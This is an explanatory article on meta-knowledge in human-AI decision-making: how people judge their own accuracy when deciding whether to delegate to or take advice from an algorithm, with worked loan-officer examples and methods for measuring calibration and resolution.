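# Meta-knowledge in human judgement: knowing when to trust oneself or an algorithm

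## What is meta-knowledge, and why does it matter when a model can also do the task?

Meta-knowledge is the ability to assess one's own capability, both on a task as a whole and on each case. A translator uses it to decide which words to look up, and a doctor uses it to decide which patients to refer. Researchers in information systems and human-computer interaction study it because many people now work with a model, meaning any algorithm, from a regression to a neural network, that can produce an answer for the cases they handle. Someone then has to decide which cases the person will judge and which to leave to the model.

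Suppose a loan officer has a model that predicts whether each applicant will repay. The example comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a study of real estate agents and finance professionals who could hand predictions to an AI. The officer judges established clients well and new clients badly, while the model does reasonably well on both. If she knows this about herself, she keeps the established clients' applications and leaves the new ones to the model. If she doesn't, she may keep applications she will misjudge, or doubt herself on established clients and give away applications she would have got right. Her skill at judging credit is the same in each case, but the bank's losses depend on how well she knows where that skill is reliable.

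### Where the idea comes from

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) defines meta-knowledge as the ability to assess one's own capabilities, or "to know what you know". It credits the idea to two earlier works, one of which is an odd fit. *Metaknowledge* (Evans and Foster, 2011) uses the word for knowledge about science that researchers can harvest from electronic publications, such as regularities in scientific claims and the beliefs and strategies behind them. It is about the scientific literature, not an individual's ability to tell her good judgements from her bad ones.

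The other work, and the better precursor, is a chapter by Guy Lories, Benoit Dardenne and Vincent Yzerbyt, which opens Yzerbyt, Lories and Dardenne's *Metacognition* (1998), a collection of psychological research on how people think about their own thinking. The same collection includes *Illusions of Knowing* (Koriat, 1998), a chapter by the psychologist Asher Koriat on the link between knowledge and meta-knowledge. Koriat begins by asking why people are generally accurate in monitoring what they know, which he finds puzzling. For example, someone who cannot recall a name may still feel, often correctly, that they know it. Koriat argues that this feeling depends on how much partial information comes to mind and how easily it comes, rather than on the mind checking whether the name is in memory before trying to fetch it.

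Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, argued that people have no direct knowledge of their own knowledge, and that their meta-knowledge is accurate only as a by-product of their knowledge being accurate. If he is right, the loan officer's confidence will mostly be deserved where her knowledge of credit is sound, because what comes to mind will mostly be true. But if she has picked up a false rule about new clients, it may come to mind just as readily and she will feel sure, so her self-knowledge would be weakest on the files where she most needs it.

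Psychologists usually treat this as metacognition, a concept that John Flavell introduced in 1979. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave it a formal structure. They split thinking into an object level, which remembers and reasons, and a meta-level, which tracks that work. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information about how well it is doing, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping its activities. For the loan officer, monitoring yields a sense of how likely she is to be right about a file, and control is the choice to decide it, study it longer or pass it on.

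When monitoring fails, control can fail too. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment from their own research programme in which people studied each item in a list for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure they would recall every item. On the test they recalled 49 per cent, having stopped studying because they wrongly felt ready. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as an optical engineer treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions can be measured. They also found that several kinds of self-judgement (how hard an item will be to learn, whether one has learnt it, whether one knows something one can't currently recall) correlate only weakly with one another, which is a reason to be cautious about treating meta-knowledge as a single trait.

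*Knowing (Not) to Know* applies this framework to work with AI. On this account, people monitor their own performance without access to the right answer, so they rely on cues such as whether a solution came quickly, whether the case feels familiar, and whether the evidence conflicts. These cues produce a confidence judgement, which can trigger control decisions such as handing the case to a model. Confidence judgements track performance better than chance, even without feedback, but people can still get a case wrong when it feels familiar and the solution comes quickly.

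### Calibration and resolution

A person can be good at judging their own ability in two quite separate ways. Calibration is how closely their average confidence matches their actual rate of success. Resolution is how well their confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong. (Researchers have several formulas for each.)

A person can have good calibration but poor resolution, even across a few judgements. In an illustration from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a loan officer believes that she has judged two of three applicants correctly, and she has, so her calibration is excellent. But she is highly confident about one of her correct judgements, equally confident about the incorrect one, and doubtful about the other correct one, so her resolution is poor.

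Resolution matters most when a person shares out work case by case. Imagine two officers who each judge 70 of 100 files correctly and expect to get 70 right. One has doubts about exactly the 30 files she will get wrong, so she can pass those to the model and lose nothing, even if the model gets them all wrong too. The other feels 70 per cent sure of every file. She is just as well calibrated, but if she must pass on 30 files, she can only choose them at random. A poorly calibrated officer who ranks her files in the right order but believes she gets 95 in 100 right will pass on sensible files, but far too few of them.

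### Delegation and advice taking

People use models in two main ways, and self-knowledge enters each at a different point. In delegation, the person hands a case to the model without first seeing its answer. In a study by Fügener and colleagues, participants sorted images into categories and could press a button to delegate an image to the model. Those who did so never saw the model's choice, and they received the same payment for its correct answers as for their own. In advice taking, the person sees the model's answer and then makes the final decision.

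In the usual laboratory study of advice taking, a person makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a second estimate. Researchers calculate the weight on advice by dividing the distance the person moved by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. That weight is about right when the advice comes from one other person picked at random, because averaging two independent guesses tends to cancel their errors. Yet people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way, according to the research that Logg, Minson and Moore review in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019).

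Taking advice from a model, unlike delegating to it, shows people where it disagrees with them. An officer who sees that the model has rejected an applicant she meant to approve has a reason to look at the file again. An officer who delegates has only her own sense of the file and a general idea of how good the model is, so a gap in her self-knowledge directly affects the decision. Advice also changes people's own judgement. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of corporate credit rating in which people's first estimates drifted towards the AI's suggestions over three sessions and overall accuracy improved. People who take advice therefore have to assess their own ability while it is changing.

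Researchers use the term "delegation" loosely. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) apply it to a programmer accepting a code suggestion already on the screen, because the programmer lets the AI's output stand, but the definitions used here class this as advice taking.

### What productive delegation requires

Fügener and colleagues set three conditions for a person and a model to do better by dividing cases between them than either would alone.

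- Complementary abilities exist. There must be some cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and others where it is the reverse.
- The delegator recognises them. Whoever hands out the work must be able to tell which cases belong with whom.
- The delegator acts on a sound rule. Recognising the right allocation achieves nothing if the person is unwilling to follow it or can't turn it into a consistent practice.

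They expect people and models to have complementary abilities wherever people can do a task but cannot fully explain how, a situation economists call Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Since no one could write down the human way of sorting images or applicants for a model to copy, a model that learns from examples finds its own way and will probably fail on different cases than people do. A person may therefore still have something to add even when the model is more accurate overall.

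Meta-knowledge helps people recognise which cases to delegate. Knowing how good the other party is helps, but Fügener and colleagues regard the ability to judge one's own performance as the most important part. They reason from a simple rule in which a person does a case if certain of the answer and delegates it otherwise. Delegating a case that the person would certainly have got wrong cannot make the result worse, however bad the model is. So a person with perfect self-knowledge could delegate well while knowing almost nothing about the model.

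An officer who feels unsure about a file usually still has some chance of judging it correctly, and if the model's chance is lower, the rule wrongly sends the file to the model. The rule is safe at the extremes, but in between it relies on the model being at least as good as an unsure human. The same conditions apply to inversion, where the model decides which cases to hand to the person. Recognition then depends on the model's own confidence score.

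### Why it is not algorithm aversion

Before researchers considered meta-knowledge, most work on why people use models badly concerned their attitudes. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is a preference for its advice over a person's. A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even when the alternative was a less accurate human forecaster. Researchers often cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues point out that participants in its control conditions chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement or another person's.

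Logg and colleagues also noticed that people may ignore an algorithm because they trust themselves too much, not because they distrust it. To separate the two explanations, they gave 202 people the same estimate of a man's weight and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Excessive faith in one's own guess should reduce reliance on the advice equally in both groups, so any difference must come from the label. People gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm shrank, however, when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024) draw a similar distinction in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, sorting studies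 by whether people are evaluating an algorithm, a human adviser, their own judgement or some combination of these.

A lack of meta-knowledge differs from either attitude because it concerns the person rather than the model, and the person is unaware of it. People can often give reasons for an attitude, and some of those reasons may be good. *Just Because We Can, Doesn’t Mean We Should* argues that refusing an algorithm can express a person's values and need not be a bias. An officer who lacks meta-knowledge can like the model, want to use it and still keep the wrong files, and the participants in Fügener and colleagues' delegation experiments behaved much like that. The two problems are easy to confuse, since an officer who dislikes the model and an officer who overrates herself will both delegate too little. To tell them apart, we need to know how confident the officer was about each file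 and whether she was right.

### Do people compare themselves with the model?

Research on industrial automation has long described people deciding whether to delegate as weighing their own chance of being right against the model's. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could control parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. A statistical model based on the operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much they used the automation.

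*Knowing (Not) to Know* takes the opposite position. Drawing on the theory of metacognition, it argues that people mainly ask whether they themselves are up to the task, and turn to AI when the answer is no, without working out whether the AI is any better. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report evidence for this view in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. In their study, people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, guided whether they accepted its suggestions. Some participants even blamed themselves for the AI's failures and kept relying on it.

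Biswas and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their 240 participants did grammar, travel-planning and visual tasks, and on every trial chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. They conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy was the main influence on this choice and that self-confidence mattered less. But both clearly mattered, and the gap between them is smaller than that summary suggests. In a single regression with both measures on the same scale, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence, each with a standard error of a little over 0.3.

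Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much participants could learn about the AI's accuracy. The AI in Biswas and colleagues' experiment was right 30 per cent of the time on one task, 60 per cent on another and 90 per cent on a third, and people saw after each trial whether it had been right, so they had good reason to form views about it. The professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* received no accuracy figure for the AI and no feedback until the end, so they had little to compare themselves with. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chong and colleagues also exposed people to good and bad experiences and still found that self-confidence was decisive.

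The answer affects how to help the loan officer. If she consults only her own confidence, a report on the model's accuracy will hardly change which files she keeps, so she needs better self-knowledge instead. If she compares her confidence in herself with her confidence in the model, she could know her own limits perfectly and still delegate badly because she misjudges the model.

The two sides of the comparison may also not be independent. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as going with whichever party is more confident on a given case. But in a randomised experiment, the same researchers found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An officer who sees "90 per cent" beside the model's prediction may become surer of her own without having learnt anything about the applicant.

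## When should a person defer to a model, in theory?

A person should delegate a case when the model has a better chance of getting it right than they do. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), which credits the result to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, puts it as an inequality. The person should decide a case x if

P(person is right about x) > P(model is right about x)

and should otherwise leave it to the model. If all mistakes cost the same, no other way of dividing the cases produces fewer of them on average.

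Both probabilities are for the individual case, so average accuracy isn't enough to decide who should judge it. A loan officer may know that she judges 70 per cent of applicants correctly and the model 75 per cent, and still not know who should take the next file. She doesn't need exact figures, only to know which chance is larger. Suppose the model has an 80 per cent chance of judging a file correctly. If her own chance is 50 per cent and she thinks it is 65, the error does no harm because she still delegates the file. If her chance is 75 per cent and she thinks it is 85, she keeps a file she should have delegated.

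Fügener and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which is to keep a case when certain and delegate it when unsure. This rule ignores the model's accuracy, so its results depend on how good the model is. Suppose the officer has an even chance of being right about each of 50 new clients. If the model judges 80 per cent of them correctly, she will get 15 more right by delegating them all. If it judges 40 per cent correctly, she will get five fewer right. Keeping the files she feels sure of can also be a mistake, because an officer who is 90 per cent sure should still delegate to a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

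Often nobody knows how good the model is on a particular kind of case. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who would ideally delegate wherever the AI's error is below a tolerable level, but can only estimate that error. It assumes that in high-stakes work, organisations delegate only where even a pessimistic estimate is low enough. They therefore delegate less than they would with full knowledge, and because they learn about the AI from the cases they give it, they find out little about how it would perform on the rest.

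### What case-by-case knowledge is worth

Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 of them established clients and 50 new. The officer judges 90 per cent of established clients and 50 per cent of new ones correctly. The model judges 70 per cent of established clients and 80 per cent of new ones correctly.

| Who decides | Correct on established clients | Correct on new clients | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
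| Officer decides everything | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Model decides everything | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Officer delegates a random half | 40 | 32.5 | 72.5 |
| Officer keeps established clients and delegates new ones | 45 | 40 | 85 |

An officer who knows only the averages should delegate all 100 files, which takes her from 70 correct to 75. To gain the other 10, she has to know which files she judges better than the model does.

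Partial knowledge of which files to keep may not be enough to beat full delegation. If she puts each file in the right pile with probability s, she can expect 60 + 25s correct. At 80 per cent accuracy in sorting she gets 80, but at 60 per cent she gets 75, the same as if she had delegated everything. An officer whose self-knowledge is poorer than that is better off delegating every file, even though she comfortably beats the model on half of them.

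An officer may get more than 85 files right if she knows more about her own mistakes than how often she makes them with each type of client. Suppose she can tell exactly which 30 files she would get wrong, five from established clients and 25 from new ones. She delegates those 30 and keeps the other 70. If the model's mistakes are independent of hers within each type of client, it gets 23.5 of the 30 right on average, for a total of 93.5. But if its mistakes overlap with hers as much as possible, it gets only 15 right and the total falls back to 85. In that case, even perfect knowledge of her own mistakes gives no better result than delegating by type of client.

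The gain disappears if the officer and the model make identical predictions, because it then makes no difference who decides. It also disappears if the model is better on every kind of case the officer can tell apart, because she should then delegate everything. If the model judged 95 per cent of established clients and 80 per cent of new ones correctly, the best achievable score would be 87.5 per cent, and deciding any files herself would lower it.

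Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace useful differences between people and models to two sources. The first is information. In their experiment on house prices, the AI worked from a table of data, while participants could also see a photograph of the house. The second is capability, since a person and a model can process the same information differently. The researchers found that both kinds of difference could produce complementarity, in which person and model together do better than either alone.

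A designer who knows how people will divide the work may therefore want a model that is less accurate overall. In the loan example, a model that judged 75 per cent of established clients and 80 per cent of new ones correctly would score 77.5 per cent alone and 85 per cent with an officer who deferred to it only on new clients. A model that judged 60 and 90 per cent correctly would score 75 per cent alone but 90 per cent with the same officer. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) proves that there is no limit to how much better a team can do with the best model for delegation than with the best model for working alone. Finding the best model for delegation is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist for several broad classes of problem.

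### Combining two opinions

Delegation ends with either the person's answer or the model's, but someone who takes advice can sometimes reach a conclusion that neither opinion would justify alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them examines the patient, a positive result means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

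For numerical estimates, the usual rule is to weight each one by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. If the model's errors have half the variance of the person's, its estimate gets twice the weight. For yes-or-no questions where the model reports its confidence, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a switch-point for a person who is equally confident about every case. This is the model confidence at which the two are equally accurate. The person should keep their own answer when the model's confidence is below that level and accept the model's answer when it is above.

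These rules work only if the weights change with the case, but people tend to keep them fixed. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this naive advice weighting. For example, a shop manager's model forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and 100 kettles. He forecasts 140 of each, but he has a reason only for the umbrellas, because he knows about an outdoor festival that isn't in the model's data. If the shop then sells 140 umbrellas and 100 kettles, splitting the difference would have given a forecast of 120 for both, and each would have been wrong by 20. Any other fixed weight would only shift error from one product to the other. He needs to trust himself on umbrellas and the model on kettles, which requires him to recognise when he knows something useful.

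In the experiment behind the term, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, following it too closely when their private information was valuable and too loosely when it wasn't, which raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, error was 25 per cent lower among people who could see which features the algorithm used, even though its workings remained hidden. Presumably they could tell which of their reasons were already reflected in its predictions. A third experiment cut error by 34 per cent by steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information.

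### When both opinions rest on the same evidence

If the officer and the model have both read the same credit report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Treating their judgements as independent is called correlation neglect. Radiologists make this mistake with AI predictions, according to a paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

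Amin and colleagues work out what the mistake costs. They picture the world as a large collection of clues, some of which the person sees and some of which the model sees. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Their person knows how reliable her own information is and how reliable the model's is, but she combines them as if they had no clues in common. Her expected squared error is then

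1/T + 2λA/T²

where A is the precision of the model's information and T is the total precision of her prior knowledge, her own information and the model's, added together as if they were separate. The first term is the error she would have if there really were no overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

Advice always improves her judgement, however weak the model, if she already has less than half of the model's information, but a weak model makes her judgement worse if she already has more than half. Suppose that her prior knowledge and her own information are equally precise and that she already has 67 per cent of the model's information. By these formulas, advice makes her judgement worse until the model's information is about 0.68 times as precise as her own. From there until it is about 1.1 times as precise, she does better with the model than either would alone. Beyond that,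 she should let the model decide by itself. If the overlap is above 75 per cent, she never does better with the model than both would alone, so whichever of the two is more accurate should decide.

The harm in this example is slight. At 67 per cent overlap, a weak model raises her expected squared error by about 2 per cent at most. The more important result is that the two do better together only within a narrow range. Amin and colleagues also conclude that if people keep double-counting, leaving the decision to the model eventually becomes best as models improve. But a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something, as long as she had clues the model lacked. They argue that a better model won't necessarily reduce the overlap, because a model that draws more clues from the same pool picks up clues the person already has and clues she lacks in roughly constant proportions.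 They suggest training models to predict what people miss.

This person already has an accurate idea of her own reliability, so the usual kind of self-knowledge wouldn't help her. She doesn't know where her evidence came from or whether the model has used it too. The theory also assumes that she is equally reliable on every case, so we can't use it to work out what she would gain from knowing which cases she judges well.

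One response is to divide cases between people and the AI instead of asking people to combine opinions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimated that the best arrangement for a fact-checking task was for the AI to decide the cases on which it was confident and for people to decide the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions on the remaining cases added negligible benefit. People responded too little to the AI, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information rather than underestimating the AI's.

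### Conditions for complementarity

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, formalised complementarity for combinations that give the person and the model fixed weights. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, instead let the decision maker judge each disagreement individually. They argue that this freedom is essential, citing a 2025 theorem by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracy can't generally beat the better of them.

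Assume that whenever person and model agree, their shared answer stands. Campagner and colleagues then prove that complementarity occurs if and only if two things are true:

- When the person overrules the model, the model is wrong more often than it is right.
- When the person gives way to the model, the person's original answer was wrong more often than it was right.

The proof works by counting. Each time the person correctly overrules the model, the pair gains one case over the model working alone, and each time the person wrongly overrules it, the pair loses one. Counting correct and wrong deferrals in the same way compares the pair with the person working alone. The theorem is therefore useful for diagnosing an experiment after the fact, but it doesn't explain how people manage to overrule the model at the right times. Campagner and colleagues attribute that skill largely to metacognitive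 sensitivity, another name for resolution, but warn that the skill and the sensitivity aren't identical. They didn't test the link with confidence data.

They checked the conditions against seven sets of clinical decisions, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Complementarity appeared in three. In the other four, clinicians were right more often than not when they deferred to the AI, but wrong more often than not when they overruled it. On knee scans, for instance, radiologists overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. The AI alone was right about 80 per cent of the time, the radiologists alone 76 per cent and the radiologists with the AI 77 per cent.

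The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their own data, clinicians kept their original answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements in the four failures, compared with 47 to 73 per cent in the three successes. Clinicians in the failures often overrode the AI, and did so too often when it was right. A stronger AI also makes the test harder to pass, because people are right in fewer of the disagreements.

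### Why experience may not show who is better

Even a doctor who knows exactly how accurate she is may never find out whether a machine is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. For each patient, she makes the choice that looks best given her own judgement, the machine's recommendation and her current opinion of the machine. She learns whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy, so her opinion stays the same when she doesn't.

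Suppose a doctor knows that her diagnostic model is one of two types. The better type flags 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 10 per cent of those without it, and the worse type flags 80 and 20 per cent. Her own accuracy lies in between. Each time a biopsy confirms a flag, the odds that she has the better model rise by a factor of 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8). Each false alarm halves those odds, so one false alarm cancels about six confirmed flags.

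Now suppose the machine really is the better type, and 10 per cent of patients have the disease. While she follows its recommendations, she sees 90 confirmed flags and 90 false alarms for every 1,000 patients, and she loses trust in it. The machine also correctly clears 810 patients, but she never finds this out because she doesn't order biopsies for them. Once she distrusts the machine, she goes by her own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients it would have cleared. Some of the results show that the machine was right, so she regains trust and starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough, which here means that at most about 40 per cent of patients have it. If the disease is more common, she eventually learns which type the machine is.

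If the machine is the worse type and the disease is common (above about 60 per cent in this example), she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is. Most of its flags turn out to be right, and the patients it misses don't get a biopsy, so she doesn't learn of those errors. Whether she becomes convinced depends on the sequence of cases she sees.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release about the research, stresses that people may keep overruling a good machine without any inherent mistrust of it. It quotes Gurkan as saying that people lack opportunities to learn from a machine "unless they account for its advice continually". Always obeying the machine wouldn't solve the problem, because in the same model, if the disease is rare enough, a doctor who does so ends up certain that the machine is the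 worse decision-maker even when it is the better one.

A doctor who decides entirely on her own judgement, and afterwards compares the machine's recommendations with the biopsy results, eventually learns which type of machine she has, whichever of the two it is. A bank could do the same by running a trial in which loan officers approve loans as before, without seeing the model's predictions, and someone later checks those predictions against repayments. The proof guarantees only that the right answer is reached eventually, so it doesn't establish how long the trial should last.

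## How is meta-knowledge measured?

Repayment records show whether a loan officer was right about each file. To measure how well she knows her limits, a researcher also has to learn how sure she was, either by asking her or by inferring it from her behaviour. The result can depend on when the researcher asks, what they pay for and which formula they use.

### Asking people how sure they are

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* used the simplest measure. After people had sorted 100 images, Fügener and colleagues asked how many they thought they had sorted correctly, and paid an extra dollar if the estimate was within five of the true number. *Knowing (Not) to Know* instead asked real estate agents for their confidence before they priced any apartments. Its second experiment, with finance and insurance workers, also asked for confidence as a percentage on every loan.

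A single overall estimate can reveal calibration but not resolution. An officer who says she judged 70 files correctly may be right, but she hasn't said which 70. If she is wrong, the estimate also can't show why. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of people rating their own memory. Someone who overrates theirs may be reluctant to give themselves a low mark, or may not notice when their memory fails.

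Case-by-case ratings of certainty can separate resolution from overconfidence if people give them as percentages. Fügener and colleagues instead had people rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Researchers can test resolution with these ratings by checking whether people were right more often when they answered 4 than when they answered 3. They can't tell whether a 3 was too high, because it doesn't stand for any particular success rate.

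It also matters when confidence is measured. An officer deciding whether to delegate a case needs to judge her own ability before working through the file, since much of the saving is lost if she has to decide the case first. People who report their confidence along with an answer can draw on their attempt at the problem, so this measure probably overstates how well they can judge their own ability when they delegate.

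### Paying for honest reports

People may shade their reports to seem modest or competent, or may not bother to think about them. A scoring rule is a payment formula designed to make honesty the best policy. The best-known one charges a penalty of

(f − c)²

where f is the probability the person states and c is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an officer believes that a client has a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, it is 0.30, and if she hedges and says 50 per cent, it is 0.25. In general, someone who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

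That works for someone who cares only about the average payment. A cautious person might still shift their answer towards 50 per cent to avoid the largest penalties. The binarized scoring rule deals with this by using the penalty to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. People should prefer a higher chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, with 732 people recruited online. Each participant saw 160 photographs of faces and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each person was to be over 21. At the end, their answer for one randomly chosen photograph determined their chance of a $5 bonus. The researchers gave few details of the formula but told participants that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning.

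Payment can also distort reports. In one of Fügener and colleagues' conditions, an image went automatically to the AI if the participant rated their certainty below 4. People in this condition tended to report higher certainty however difficult the image was, and the researchers suspect that some of them reported a 4 just to keep the image.

### Ability, net confidence and calibration

Caplin and colleagues turn each slider position into two numbers. The first, R, records whether the participant was right. It is 1 if their stated probability was on the correct side of 50 per cent, 0 if it was on the wrong side and 0.5 if it was exactly 50. The second, K, is their confidence, which is the larger of the stated probability and 100 per cent minus that probability. A participant who puts the chance of "over 21" at 20 per cent is 80 per cent confident that the correct answer is "under 21".

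Averaging over all the photographs a person judged without help gives three measures:

- Ability: A = E[R]
- Net confidence: N = E[K − R]
- Calibration: C = −|N|

Ability is expected accuracy, and net confidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Calibration is the absolute value of net confidence with a minus sign, so it ignores the direction of the error and is at best zero. For example, someone who is right 65 per cent of the time and 75 per cent confident on average has a net confidence of +10 points, while someone equally accurate but 55 per cent confident has a net confidence of −10. Both have a calibration of −10, although the first will tend to keep too many cases and the second will tend to delegate too many.

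### Equal calibration, different knowledge

Suppose Anna and Beth each judge ten yes-or-no cases and get eight right. Anna says she is 80 per cent sure of each answer. Beth says she is 85 per cent sure of the eight she gets right and 60 per cent sure of the two she gets wrong.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Net confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 |

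Both are perfectly calibrated by Caplin and colleagues' measure, but only Beth's confidence shows which judgements are wrong, so only she could pick the right cases to delegate.

The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the average of the squared penalties described above, applied here to people's confidence that their own answers are right, so lower is better. Anna's is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16, and Beth's is (8 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.09. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way of splitting it:

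Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy times the error rate, which is 0.16 for both women. To find the other two parts, researchers group the cases by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. Anna has only one group, and her stated confidence matches her success rate, so both are zero. Beth has a calibration error of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.16.

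So Beth is perfectly calibrated by one formula and not by the other. Her average confidence matched her success rate, but she succeeded every time she said 85 per cent and failed every time she said 60. (If that continued over hundreds of cases, she should reverse her answer whenever she felt 60 per cent sure.) Two studies that both report "calibration" may therefore measure different things.

### Measuring resolution

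Counting how often people are right when asked whether they know an answer is a flawed measure of resolution, because someone who gets 90 per cent of answers right can score 90 per cent by always saying yes. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they tested language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. Of three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on this simple count, at 91 per cent, but was the worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones once they allowed for its tendency to say yes.

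The area under the type 2 ROC curve avoids the problem. ("Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer, not about the world.) The researcher picks a cut-off, counts any confidence above it as high, and works out what share of the person's correct answers had high confidence and what share of the wrong ones did. Plotting one share against the other for every possible cut-off gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Beth scores 1, the maximum, and Anna scores 0.5, the same as someone whose confidence is random.

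This area depends on how hard the task is, but not on whether someone is generally bold or timid. If the task is so hard that someone guesses on every case, they will be right about half the time by luck, and they couldn't tell which guesses were lucky however good their self-knowledge was.

Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is an attempt to allow for this. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case:

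d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

In the photograph task, the hit rate is the share of over-21s the person calls over 21, and the false alarm rate is the share of under-21s they call over 21. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Rates of 84 and 16 per cent give a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone with ideal insight into their own judgements would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a person's d′ is 2 and their meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency, and interpret 0.7 as meaning that 30 per cent of the evidence behind the person's decisions is lost when they judge their confidence.

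Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data and found that none was ideal. Moving from hard to easy versions of a task raised both meta-d′ and the area under the curve by more than two standard deviations, but lowered the ratio by only about 0.2. The ratio therefore mostly removes the effect of task difficulty, as its inventors intended. Rahnev warns that a ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean that evidence was lost, because the ratio can also fall for other reasons, such as people shifting their standard for what counts as "sure".

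The ratio was also unstable. When 70 people did the same task on six days, its reliability from one day to another was only 0.42 (1 would be perfect agreement), even with 400 trials a day. Average confidence, which is used to calculate calibration, was much more reliable, at above 0.86. If a study measures people's resolution in only one session, some of the differences it finds between them may be day-to-day variation.

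Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. Few studies of delegation have nearly that many. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, real estate agents priced four apartments each, so an agent's accuracy could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Group averages can still be informative, but we can learn little about an individual agent from their calibration score. Meta-d′ also needs a task with two options, so it can't be used for pricing apartments or for choosing among the ten labels that Fügener and colleagues offered for each image.

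The area under the curve is arguably more useful than the ratio to a bank deciding whether an officer should choose which files to delegate. The ratio measures how well she uses the evidence she has. But if the files are so hard that she has little evidence, she may have a ratio of 1 and still be unable to pick out her mistakes.

### Inferring self-knowledge from delegation

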